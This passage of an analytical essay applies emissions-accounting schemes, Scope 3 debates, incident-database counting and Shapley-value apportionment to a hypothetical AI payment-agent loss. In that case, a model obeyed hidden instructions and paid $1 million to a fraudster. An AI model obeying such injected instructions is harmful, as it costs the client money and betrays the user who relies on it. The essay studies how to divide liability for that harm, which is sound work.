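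This scheme assigns the coal mine no emissions because emissions pass only from seller to buyer, and the mine sold its coal before anyone burned it. The result would be quite different if the mine had released the gases. Lenzen and colleagues give the example of food in a glass jar, where most of the ecological footprint, measured in hectares of land, arises at the sand mine at the start of the chain. The sand mine keeps 4 of the 8.8 hectares, and the person who eats the food receives 0.42. Lenzen and colleagues consider this reasonable because a buyer five transactions away has little influence over how anyone digs up sand.

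They argue that value added is a proxy for control, because a firm that transforms its inputs usually adds a lot of value, while one that merely passes them on adds little. This proxy is rough. If coal had cost $10,000 instead of $40,000, the steelworks would have added $90,000 and kept 90 tonnes, even though its furnace and its options for running it would have been the same. Organisations that tried the method objected that value added also depends on what customers want and which resources are scarce. Some proposed using operating surplus instead, because a firm could spend that money on reducing the damage. Lenzen and colleagues replied that this would make the results depend on how statisticians group firms into industries.

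Some of the resistance was practical. One company had already accepted responsibility for all of its suppliers' greenhouse gas emissions and published targets for cutting them. It expected the public to be suspicious if a new method lowered its reported emissions by assigning some of them to others. Lenzen and colleagues also foresaw that a campaign group might dislike shared responsibility after years of teaching shoppers that they were responsible for solving the problem.

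### Company inventories and the three scopes

Most companies that report their emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol rather than any of these schemes. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development first published this set of standards in 2001. It sorts a company's emissions into three scopes, which *What's Scope 3 Good For?* (Condon, 2023) illustrates with the American retailer Target. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its delivery vans and the gas boilers in its shops. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, such as the electricity for its lights. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, both upstream and downstream, such as those from the factory that made the shoes Target sells and from the petrol that customers burn on the way to buy them.

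In the bridge chain, the steelworks would report 100 tonnes under Scope 1. The builder would report the same 100 tonnes under Scope 3 as purchased goods, and so would the town if it kept an inventory. The mine would report them under Scope 3 as emissions from the use of a product it sold. The four inventories would add up to 400 tonnes, and whether that is a mistake depends on how people use the total.

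These inventories now carry legal weight. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) lists more than 40 jurisdictions that have adopted, or plan to adopt, an international disclosure rule based on the Protocol. California is preparing its own programme, which will require companies to disclose emissions in all three scopes.

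A company can usually work out its Scope 1 and 2 emissions from its fuel records and energy bills. Scope 3 is much harder to work out and covers 15 categories under the standard. *Scope 3* (2024), a review from the Washington firm Green Strategies, cites an estimate that an average company has 3,000 suppliers for every $1 billion it spends. Only about a third of supply-chain emissions come from a company's direct suppliers. The rest come from suppliers' suppliers, which the company may never have heard of.

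Companies fill the gaps with estimates. The builder, for example, might look up the average emissions per dollar of steel and multiply by the $100,000 it spent. If the published average is one kilogram per dollar, it reports 100 tonnes. If its consultants switch to a database that gives 0.8 kilograms, the figure drops to 80 tonnes with no change in actual emissions. The review from Green Strategies criticizes this, and the Protocol itself acknowledges that a falling inventory may not correspond to falling emissions. If the builder keeps the original database but switches to a cleaner steelworks that charges the same price, its estimate stays at 100 tonnes. The review acknowledges that downstream figures can be more useful. A manufacturer that redesigns an appliance to use 10% less electricity can be fairly confident about the saving.

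Another disagreement is over how to count purchases of renewable electricity. Apple's manufacturing emissions in 2025 were about 8 million tonnes if the calculation counts the certificates and contracts for clean power in its supply chain, and about 32 million if it uses the actual mix of power on suppliers' local grids. Mooldijk and Fraser (2026), in *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains*, think the lower figure probably overstates what those purchases achieved. They also point out that under the local-grid method, a company that helps its suppliers finance new solar farms gets the same result as one that does nothing.

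### Passing emissions along with the product

Robert Kaplan of Harvard and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford, cited by McDonald and colleagues, argue that Scope 3 figures are not credible because they rely on industry-average data and permissive assumptions. In 2021 Kaplan and Ramanna proposed E-liability accounting, in which a company treats emissions much as it treats the cost of materials. The company adds the emissions it releases to those transferred with the goods it bought, then allocates the total among its products. When it sells a product, that product's emissions move to the buyer's ledger.

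The steelworks would enter 100 tonnes in its ledger and transfer them to the builder with the steel. The builder would then transfer them to the town with the bridge. Each tonne is on only one ledger at a time. Once every sale is complete, the distribution is the same as under consumption-based accounting, but the figures come from measurement at each stage. Because the builder would receive the steelworks' own figure, a steelworks that cut its emissions could prove it to customers and perhaps charge more.

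Under this system the mine is never assigned the 100 tonnes, because entries only move down the supply chain from the place of release, whereas under Scope 3 it is assigned all of them. The difference matters greatly to companies that sell fuel, since most oil and gas emissions occur when customers burn the fuel.

In October 2025 ExxonMobil and other companies from high-emitting industries launched Carbon Measures, an initiative that appears to favour a ledger of this kind. The NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, objected in 2026 that companies could pass their emissions down the chain until the emissions reached final consumers and disappeared from corporate accounts. It argues that Scope 3 emissions are often the most direct result of a company's main decisions, such as an oil company's choice to open new fields or a carmaker's choice to build petrol engines. It also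 argues that companies have more control than they admit even over their supply chains, since several firms changed suppliers quickly during the pandemic.

Carbon Measures has replied that it intends to complement the existing system, not replace it. NewClimate is sceptical, partly because ExxonMobil has publicly called the Protocol's method flawed and sets no Scope 3 targets. NewClimate's objection is sound if a ledger replaces Scope 3, but much weaker if companies have to publish both. The objection is also primarily about responsibility for emissions rather than money. Consumers would pay only if a tax or law attached a cost to the tonnes in the ledger, or if firms raised their prices.

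NewClimate would rather spend less time on allocation and judge companies by whether they make particular changes. For example, a carmaker could be judged by its date for ending production of combustion engines. This resembles Goodin's approach to responsibility, in which each party has its own task and nobody needs to calculate shares.

In July, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its corporate standards with that of the International Organization for Standardization into a single standard covering all three scopes. The two organisations plan a public consultation for the second quarter of 2027, and GHG Protocol expects to publish the final text in the fourth quarter of 2028. The 2011 Scope 3 standard therefore remains current.

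A provisional draft from March 2026 addresses some of the problems with averages. According to Leggieri's *What The GHG Protocol Scope 3 Revisions Mean For Businesses*, companies would have to cover 95% of their Scope 3 emissions and show separately which figures are based on activity data and which on spending or industry averages. Another proposal would require companies to publish three statements: one for physical emissions, one that takes account of certificates and similar contracts, and one for the effects of their investments and other actions. Apple's figures of 8 million and 32 million tonnes would then both appear, under different headings.

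### Who plays which part in the payment-agent case

The harm in the payment-agent case is not a physical emission, so its parties match those in the bridge chain only by analogy, and other matches are possible. The developer most resembles the extractor, since it supplies the raw material, a flawed model, that everyone after it uses. The deployer resembles the producer, because its software connected a model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions to a tool that moves money. The user resembles the consumer, because the user's demand for bookkeeping set the agent to work. The earners are the firms that made money from the agent.

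We need prices to apply the schemes that depend on income. Suppose the developer charges the deployer $100 a month for the user's share of the model and spends $40 of that on computing power, while the deployer charges the user $200. The $1 million would then be divided as follows.

| Scheme | Computing supplier | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-based | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
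| Consumption-based | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Extraction-based | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Income-based | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Shared, if the loss starts with the developer | $0 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Shared, if the loss starts with the deployer | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The choice of producer is open to challenge. The deployer could argue that the loss occurred at the accounting firm, which ran the agent and approved the payment, and that the firm, as the user, should owe the full sum under production-based accounting. Deciding where the harm from a mistaken payment occurred already involves a judgment about who was at fault, whereas anyone can see where a steelworks burned its coal.

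Consumption-based accounting has a worse problem, because it would assign the entire loss to the victim. The accounting firm sells bookkeeping to its clients, and one of those clients lost the money. If we followed the service to its final buyer, as we followed the steel to the town, we would reach that client. An E-liability ledger would have the same result. NewClimate's worry about final consumers is therefore more serious here than it is for carbon, where the harm from any one product spreads across the world. Anyone who borrowed these schemes for AI would have to stop the chain one step before the victim.

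A ledger also needs something to record at the time of sale. The steelworks has already released its 100 tonnes when it sells the steel, but the client lost the money long after the developer supplied the model. The developer is therefore like the mine, whose customers burn the coal later. In its ledger entry, the developer could pass on a record of the model's known weaknesses, including how often it obeyed hidden instructions in tests. This record wouldn't determine how to divide the $1 million, but a deployer that had received it would find it harder to explain why it left out the payee check.

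Under the three scopes, every party would report the full loss. The deployer would report $1 million as its direct harm, the developer would report it as harm from the use of its product, and the user would report it as harm from a service it bought. The reports would add up to $3 million, so a court could not use them to set what each party owes, but each party would see the whole loss it had a part in.

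Extraction-based accounting appeals for AI partly because, as with coal, a few suppliers serve very many customers. A regulator could reach most of the AI market by supervising a handful of developers. The method also suits coal because a coal seam can't be moved, but this reason doesn't apply to AI, since a developer can move to another country and anyone can copy a model's files.

Income-based accounting spreads the loss most widely. It even charges $200,000 to the computing supplier, which rented out machines and had no say in how anyone used them. The user pays nothing because its income from the client came at the end of the chain, after the point where we placed the harm. The user did not read what it approved, but this does not affect its share.

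Under the shared scheme, what each party owes depends on where the loss began. If it began with the model's flaw, the developer owes $600,000 and the other two careless parties also pay something, which makes the scheme seem fairer. If it began when the deployer connected the model to payments without a check, the developer owes nothing, because shares pass only downstream. Measurements establish where emissions begin, but the flaw and the missing check were both necessary for the $1 million loss, and the scheme offers no way to choose between them.

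Even if everyone agreed to start with the developer, value added would be a poor guide to how much control it had. Suppose the developer had released the model free with open weights, meaning that anyone may download and run its files. The deployer now pays the $40 for computing power itself and still charges the user $200. The formula would divide by zero for a firm with no sales, but the natural reading is that a developer that earned nothing from the model keeps none of the loss. All of it passes to the deployer, which adds $160 to a product worth $200 and so owes $800,000. The user owes the remaining $200,000. The developer trained the same model, ran the same tests and knew about the same flaw, but its share has fallen from $600,000 to zero because it changed the price.

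Lenzen and colleagues acknowledged that, similarly, a business that extracts a cheap resource, causes great environmental damage and adds little value to the resource would have only a small share of the responsibility. They defended this by arguing that responsibility should depend on knowledge of the process and influence over it, not the size of the damage, and that the industries demanding the resource have more knowledge and influence. That defence doesn't work for the free model, because its developer knew more about the flaw than anyone downstream.

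The developer of an open-weight model has less control after release, since it cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. But before release it had complete control over what to publish and what warnings to attach. The rule would also excuse a developer just as fully if it ran the model on its own servers, let everyone use it for free and could correct it at any time.

Lenzen and colleagues wrote that the shares should ideally reflect influence over production, financial control, the capacity to innovate and the freedom to change suppliers or buyers. They used value added as a proxy for control and influence. This proxy doesn't work for the free model, so dividing the $1 million by control requires a different measure.

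## When double counting is an error

Control is hard to divide because several parties can each have enough of it to prevent the whole harm. Corporate emissions reporting accepts this overlap, so the four parties in the bridge chain would report a total of 400 tonnes although the steelworks released only 100. Worland (2026) writes in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* that the dispute over who is responsible for each ton could reshape climate policy. Part of that dispute is whether a total like 400 is a mistake.

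### The dispute over Scope 3

At a 2022 Environmental Law Institute forum, Pankaj Bhatia of the World Resources Institute defended double counting of emissions. If an oil company were responsible only for emissions from production, it could leave the emissions from burning its fuel to its customers. Bhatia thought that the company and its customers share responsibility, and that a company's decisions can affect the whole value chain.

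Two lawyers on the panel were less comfortable. Corinne Snow pointed out that a company's Scope 3 emissions are everybody else's Scope 1, so a company might have to answer to a regulator for the accuracy of other firms' figures. Paul Davies noted that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol acknowledges the double counting, but he saw a problem with holding companies accountable for the result.

In the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's essay series *What is GHG Accounting?*, Michael Gillenwater objects to the reasoning behind Scope 3. In his example, ten people throw rocks at a window and break it, and ten others knowingly gathered the rocks for them. All twenty are to blame, because blame follows causal influence and any number of people can influence the same event. Gillenwater argues that Scope 3 treats emissions the same way, and that this is unworkable for an inventory. Every tonne has a long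 chain of causes, so if influence were enough, a company could report almost any tonne in the world. If a company had to be the sole cause, it would report no indirect emissions. He writes that giving each company a percentage of the causation would require a new accounting field for causality.

He would assign each tonne to one company by a fixed rule based on physical flows of matter or energy, without claiming that the rule tracks causes. That rule does not work in the payment-agent case, because no physical flow connects the developer to the lost money. His objection to percentages is also weaker for a court, which examines one loss in detail and doesn't have to account for millions of tonnes every year.

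Bhatia and Gillenwater can both be right, because they want the figures for different purposes. Bhatia wants to show companies where they could act, and for that it does no harm if four of them count the same furnace's emissions. But if a government charged $50 for every tonne in every inventory, it would collect $20,000 from the bridge chain for 100 tonnes, or $200 for each tonne actually emitted. Similarly, if the steelworks cut its emissions by 10 tonnes, all four parties could truthfully report a 10-tonne fall, and their reports would add up to a 40-tonne fall.

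Comparisons between scopes go wrong for the same reason. Companies often say that their Scope 3 emissions are far larger than their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* argues that something counted repeatedly will tend to look larger than something counted once.

### Separate statements for separate purposes

In a 2024 essay for the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, Gillenwater and Derik Broekhoff proposed replacing Scope 3 with two reports. One would be an inventory with narrow boundaries, the same for every company in an industry, so that the figures could be compared and added. All chocolate makers, for example, would include the main emissions from growing cacao, whether or not they owned the farms. The other would estimate what a company's actions had changed, compared with what would have happened without them.

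The two can differ greatly. If the builder switches to a cleaner steelworks, the emissions in its inventory fall. But the old steelworks may sell its steel to another builder, in which case total emissions change little.

GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) discusses a similar idea. Besides the three statements for physical emissions, certificates and the effects of a company's actions, it considers a fourth for indicators not measured in tonnes, such as money spent on mitigation projects. It leaves open whether the new statements would be compulsory and whether they may overlap. ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, said in its *Action and Market Instruments (AMI) request for information* (2026) that it would support the statements only if they were mutually exclusive.

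In July, GHG Protocol advised early adopters of the approach not to net one category against another. For instance, a chocolate company that pays for cleaner equipment on dairy farms should not subtract the avoided emissions from its physical inventory.

Separate statements prevent a company from mixing its own figures, but people could still add up different companies' physical inventories, which would still include Scope 3. Those totals would be meaningful only if a rule assigned each tonne of emissions to one company.

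### Three tallies for one harm

The same separation applies to harm. The owner of Gillenwater's window can blame twenty people but needs only one new window. After the payment-agent loss, we need one tally for compensation, another for blame and duties, and a third for penalties.

Compensation has to add up to the loss because its purpose is to put the client back where it would have been. The law therefore bars a victim from recovering the same loss twice, which American lawyers call the one-satisfaction rule. The rule limits what the client collects, but the amounts that defendants owe can overlap. Under joint and several liability, the developer, the deployer and the user could each owe the full $1 million, for a total of $3 million on paper. Once the user has paid $300,000, the client can collect only $700,000 more from the other two.

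Having several legal grounds for its claim does not let the client collect more. If it sues the user for both breach of contract and negligence and wins on both, it still collects $1 million. But it can also claim for a separate loss, such as $20,000 in late fees it had to pay because the money was missing.

Many American courts don't deduct a payout by the client's own insurer from what the defendants owe. This doesn't necessarily mean the client is paid twice, because the insurer can usually reclaim its money from the damages.

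Blame and duties have no such limit. The two assassins in Levy's example were each fully responsible for the same death, and the three parties in version A can each have a duty that would have saved the whole $1 million. (Payments large enough to give all three an incentive to take care can also exceed the loss.) Double counting is an error only when someone adds up blame or duties as if they were money. If the deployer installs a payee check and all three firms report that they helped to prevent a $1 million loss, an industry body that added up their reports would announce $3 million of prevented losses.

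Penalties may exceed the loss because they serve purposes other than compensation, and whoever sets a penalty should state which purpose it serves. A common reason for a higher penalty is that many offenders escape. Suppose that each deployer that omits certain checks loses its clients $1 million, and that regulators catch only one in four of these deployers. A $1 million fine would cost them $250,000 on average, and a $4 million fine would cost them $1 million on average. But if two regulators each fine the same deployer $4 million for this reason, they adjust for the chance of escape twice, and the average rises to $2 million.

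Another reason is that some harms give nobody a claim. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks companies disclose to investors. They argue that harms such as disinformation fall on the public at large, so companies may never have to pay for them unless an authority imposes a fine. They cite the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. They also suggest that one incident may be too small compared with the revenue of a company like Alphabet to matter to investors, which would be a reason to scale fines to turnover.

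Fines go to the state, but punitive damages, which American courts award for especially bad conduct, usually go to the victim on top of compensation. Because they are a punishment, a court must justify them by the defendant's conduct and cannot simply count the client's loss again.

### When everyone is responsible and nobody acts

When duties overlap, each party may count on a safeguard that it expects another to provide, so an action that seems to have several protections may have none. In the payment-agent case, the developer may assume that deployers will put ordinary software checks around the model. The deployer may rely on the user to read each approval request. The user may assume that a product sold for paying bills checks the accounts it pays.

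Emissions targets can fail in the same way. Broekhoff and Gillenwater point out that a company can set a Scope 3 target and expect its suppliers to meet it while doing nothing itself. Suppose the builder and the town each promise a 10-tonne cut because they expect the steelworks to replace its furnace, while the steelworks waits for its customers to help pay for a new one. The builder and the town have then promised 20 tonnes of cuts in total, but emissions haven't fallen. Broekhoff and Gillenwater cite a survey from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, in which 67% of responding companies named doubts about their ability to cut Scope 3 emissions as a barrier to setting targets. One company described working with suppliers as "high effort and low reward".

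Gillenwater's remedy comes from project management. Colleagues may help one another with everything, but the manager assigns each task to one named person, because accountability means little if everyone is responsible for every task. Goodin's lifeguards, by contrast, each have a duty to watch the whole pool, and they protect swimmers only if neither looks away on the assumption that the other is watching. Firms in a supply chain can follow both ideas by having several safeguards against the same loss and making one party responsible for each. The deployer would be responsible for checking the payee and the user for reading requests, and neither could count the other's work as its own.

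### Counting AI incidents

Mixing these tallies in incident statistics can put blame on the wrong company. Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he warns that without good figures, people will blame even the most responsible company in the sector for harm that the least responsible one caused.

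Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. The databases often describe the same event, so the researchers first removed double counting by merging duplicate records and treating later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. When in doubt, they kept records separate, because leaving a duplicate was better than losing an incident through a mistaken merge.

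A language model then read each incident's records and news articles and identified the parties in three positions, using definitions based on the AI Act. The deployer used the system under its own authority. The provider developed the system and put it on the market or into service under its own name. The upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. In the payment-agent case, the deployer would be the accounting firm, the provider would be the maker of the bookkeeping agent, and the upstream provider would be the developer of the model. For each position, the language model recorded whether the sources named a party, described one without naming it (such as "a US regional bank"), or left it unknown.

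A second model independently coded a sample. The two agreed well on providers, at 0.86 to 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but less well on deployers, at 0.66 to 0.84. It therefore seems harder to establish who was running a system than who made it.

For 1,901 of the incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could compare the harm with what a company involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after it. In half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, but in 24% of those where they only deployed it. This fits the worry that firms leave a risk to whoever built the system, but the evidence is weak because a few companies dominate the sample. Tesla, which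 warned investors early about crashes involving its driver-assistance features, had disclosed the risk in 93% of its incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues don't publish totals for how often they could name a party in each of the three positions, but some of their other figures show large gaps. In 1,706 (45%) of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. Counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901, but this comparison covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it doesn't show that model developers are seldom involved. It leaves out OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

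Four of the paper's examples show what goes wrong if we count incidents by position and then add the counts.

| Incident | Deployers | Providers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers | 1 (Stanford researchers) | 5 (Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft) | 6 |
| Hackers take over Instagram accounts through a support chatbot | 1 (Meta) | 1 (Meta) | 2 |
| A warehouse robot punctures a can of bear repellent | 1 (Amazon) | 0 (unknown) | 1 |
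| Gemini tells a student to die | 0 (private use) | 1 (Google) | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Four incidents are counted as ten. Meta appears twice for one failure because it both built and ran the chatbot. The maker of the warehouse robot does not appear, although the accident put 24 workers in hospital. A ranking of providers would therefore exaggerate the number of incidents and show none for that manufacturer.

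Lists by company have the same faults. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page includes an incident in which share links allegedly exposed over 100,000 conversations from several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Qwen, Mistral and Grok. If the makers of these six chatbots each have the incident on their own page, adding up the pages counts it six times. Some pages don't describe a company, such as the one for *Misinformation spreaders*, which the database lists as the deployer of a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023. Definitions of a deployer also differ. The database lists the hackers in the Instagram case as deployers alongside Meta, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta.

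When they report results by company, Allmendinger and colleagues avoid double counting by giving each incident a total weight of one. They divide that weight equally among the incident's deployers, or among its providers if they can identify no deployer, so two deployers would get half an incident each. This keeps the total right, but the weights do not measure shares of blame. If all three firms in the payment-agent case filed with the SEC, the accounting firm would receive the whole incident because it is the deployer under the AI Act's definition. The company that left out the payee check and the developer that knew about the flaw would receive none.

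## Measuring how much each party contributed

Dividing an incident equally among its deployers keeps the total at one but ignores what each deployer did. To divide the client's $1 million by contribution, a court needs a percentage for each party. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that investigators can trace every AI output back through human choices, from the goal a developer set for the model to the prompt a user typed. Courts could then grade each party by how specific its intentions were and how well it could foresee the harm. These grades would not give percentages, however, and Hilbert lists the size of each party's share as one of four remaining gaps.

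### Why losses do not add up

If two factories emit 60 and 40 tonnes, closing the second prevents 40 tonnes whether or not the first closes. In the payment-agent case, however, the effect of the payee check depends on the circumstances. In version A, the check would have prevented the whole loss. In version B, it would have prevented the whole loss if the user had read the request and none of it otherwise. We can't measure what the missing check contributed without first saying what the user did.

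Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, address this with cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing the costs or benefits of a joint activity. For every possible group S of wrongdoers, they define v(S) as the loss that would have occurred if only the members of S had acted wrongly. We can observe only the actual loss, when everyone acted wrongly. The other values are hypothetical. In version A, v is $1 million for all three parties together and zero for any smaller group. In version B, it is also $1 million for the developer and deployer together, and for the developer and user together.

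One of their examples has the same structure as version B. Three firms pour a chemical into a pond, where the salmon die if the total exceeds 75 units. One firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. The salmon would have survived if the largest polluter had stopped, but not if only one of the smaller firms had. Because the harm depends on a threshold, the firms' individual effects on it do not add up the way their 110 units of chemical do.

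### From causes to degrees

Four measures give the following results for the developer, the deployer and the user, in that order.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

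Under the but-for test, a lapse caused the loss if the loss would not have happened without it. We correct one party's lapse, leave everyone else's conduct as it was, and see how much of the loss disappears. In version A, each party accounts for 100% and the total is 300%. In version B, the developer is the only cause. Sometimes nobody is a cause under this test. If two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either could have destroyed alone, neither camper is a cause, because the lodge would have burned without that camper's fire.

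The NESS test avoids that result and counts all three parties as causes in both versions of the payment-agent case, but it does not measure how much each contributed. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. Before a 10-unit train crosses, one person leaves a 6-unit load on the bridge and two others leave 3 units each. The test counts all three people as causes, although the 6-unit load was enough to bring down the bridge together with the train and neither 3-unit load was.

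In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern assign each party a degree of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no answer. A party that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0. For any other party, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

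In version A, every lapse is decisive, so all three parties have a degree of 1. In version B, the developer's degree is still 1, but the deployer's missing check would be decisive only if the user had read the request. That is one change to the facts, so the deployer's degree is 1/2. The user's degree is also 1/2, because the user's failure to read the request would be decisive only if the deployer had made the check. The degrees add up to 3 in version A and 2 in version B, so they cannot be used directly as shares of a payment.

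Degrees of responsibility also depend on how an analyst describes the events. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the analyst's diagram includes only the two throws, each child has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree can rise to 1 and Billy's falls to 0.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what it believed before acting. Suppose the deployer thought there was an even chance that the user would read a request for a fraudulent payment. In version A, reading alone would stop the payment, so the deployer's degree of responsibility is 0 if the user reads the request and 1 if not, an average of 1/2. In version B, even a careful reader would need the flag to stop the payment, so the deployer's degree is 1 if the user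 reads the request and 1/2 if not, an average of 3/4. The more likely the deployer thought the user was to read the request, the less blame it bears for the missing check in version A and the more it bears in version B.

A deployer that had never heard of hidden instructions would bear no blame under this definition. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge the problem and suggest that a court might instead consider what the party should have known. They leave out intentions and the alternatives open to each party, so their "blame" covers only part of what moral philosophers mean by the word.

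### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a loss into shares that always add up to the total. To calculate it, we imagine the lapses happening one after another, assign each party the amount its lapse adds to the loss, and average those amounts over every possible order. The orders are used only for the calculation, so some are unrealistic, such as those in which the user approves the payment before the developer has trained the model.

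| Order of lapses | Who completes the loss in version A | Who completes the loss in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | User | Deployer |
| Developer, user, deployer | Deployer | User |
| Deployer, developer, user | User | Developer |
| Deployer, user, developer | Developer | Developer |
| User, developer, deployer | Deployer | Developer |
| User, deployer, developer | Developer | Developer |

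In version A, each party completes the loss in two of the six orders, so each owes a third, or about $333,000. In version B, the developer completes it in four orders and the deployer and user in one each, so the developer owes about $667,000 and the other two about $167,000 each.

For any number of parties n, the share of party i is the sum, over every group S that does not include i, of

[s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

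where s is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to the loss. In version B, the deployer adds $1 million only when the developer comes before it and the user comes after it. That happens in one order out of six.

Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches what courts are trying to do. The deployer in version B may have contributed to the harm even though it was not a necessary cause. The shares add up to the total damages, so they could serve as a benchmark when one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and wants the others to repay their parts.

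*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the same method to firms that fixed prices together and sets out the properties that recommend it. Firms whose participation had identical effects pay the same, and a firm that had no effect pays nothing. The division doesn't depend on the currency, or on whether a court handles several losses together or separately. If the client in the payment-agent case also claimed $20,000 in late fees that arose in the same way, the court could divide them with the $1 million or on their own, and each party would owe the same total. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties.

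Even so, the Shapley value doesn't capture every difference in how parties contribute. On the bridge, the person with the 6-unit load gets two thirds and the others a sixth each, the same split as in version B. But the 6-unit load was sufficient to bring down the bridge and not necessary, while the developer's flaw was necessary for the loss and not sufficient. Someone who thinks this difference should affect what people pay will not be satisfied with the Shapley value.

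### What the shares depend on

Someone must decide who the parties are before the calculation can start. Adding an irrelevant person doesn't change the other parties' shares. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, three people push a car off a mountain while a man is speeding on a distant highway, and his share is zero. Adding the fraudster to the payment-agent case does change the other shares, because the loss could not have happened without him. In version A, all four parties would owe $250,000 each. In version B, the developer and the fraudster would each owe five twelfths, or about $417,000, and the deployer and user would each owe about $83,000. Nobody can collect from the fraudster, so the client would bear his share unless the court reassigned it.

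A company could also change its share by reorganising. Suppose the deployer in version A had split the payee check between two subsidiaries, so that it worked only if both did their part, and neither did. Each subsidiary would owe a twelfth of the loss, so the deployer's total share would fall from a third to a sixth. If each subsidiary had instead been responsible for a complete check of its own, and both had left it out, the total would rise to a half. The deployer would pay three times as much for arranging two independent safeguards as for arranging one that depended on both subsidiaries, although the client was equally unprotected in both cases. Lenzen and colleagues designed their emissions shares to resist this kind of manipulation by intermediaries, but Shapley shares do not resist it.

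The shares also depend on what counts as normal conduct. Ferey and Dehez measure losses against a "normal course of events" in which nobody acts wrongly, so a court must first decide which acts were wrong. The developer may argue that every language model sometimes obeys hidden text, and the user may argue that hardly anyone reads approval requests. If the court accepts either argument, it treats that party's conduct as normal and divides the loss among the remaining parties.

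| What the court treats as normal | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three lapses | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| The model's flaw | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| The missing check | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The unread approval | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

In version B, the developer's share ranges from nothing to the whole loss, although the facts are the same in every row. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a definition of causation that takes normality into account, because people's ideas of what is normal affect what they call a cause. Such a definition makes the assumption about what is normal visible, but a court still has to choose the standard for normality.

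Another objection is that Shapley shares don't account for fault. In version A, all three parties owe the same amount, although the deployer left out an easy safeguard and nobody knows how to remove the developer's flaw entirely. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) answer this objection by dividing damages according to both causation and degree of misconduct. Their later article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, connects this method to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that also considers causation first and then responsibility.

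Their method gives each party a weight for its misconduct and uses the weights to put the parties in a random order. We draw the last party first, with chances in proportion to the weights, and then draw the next-to-last the same way from those that remain. Suppose the court gives the deployer a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1. In version A, the last party always completes the loss, and the deployer is last three-fifths of the time. It therefore owes $600,000 and the others owe $200,000 each, as the court intended.

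The same weights work badly in version B. The deployer owes $150,000, less than it did when all the weights were equal, and the user's share rises from $167,000 to $300,000. This happens because a greater weight tends to place the deployer last, after the other two parties have already caused the full loss. The court could instead multiply the original Shapley shares by the weights and rescale them to total $1 million. The developer would then owe $500,000, the deployer $375,000 and the user $125,000. This method adjusts sensibly for fault in both versions, but it lacks some of the properties that make the Shapley value attractive.

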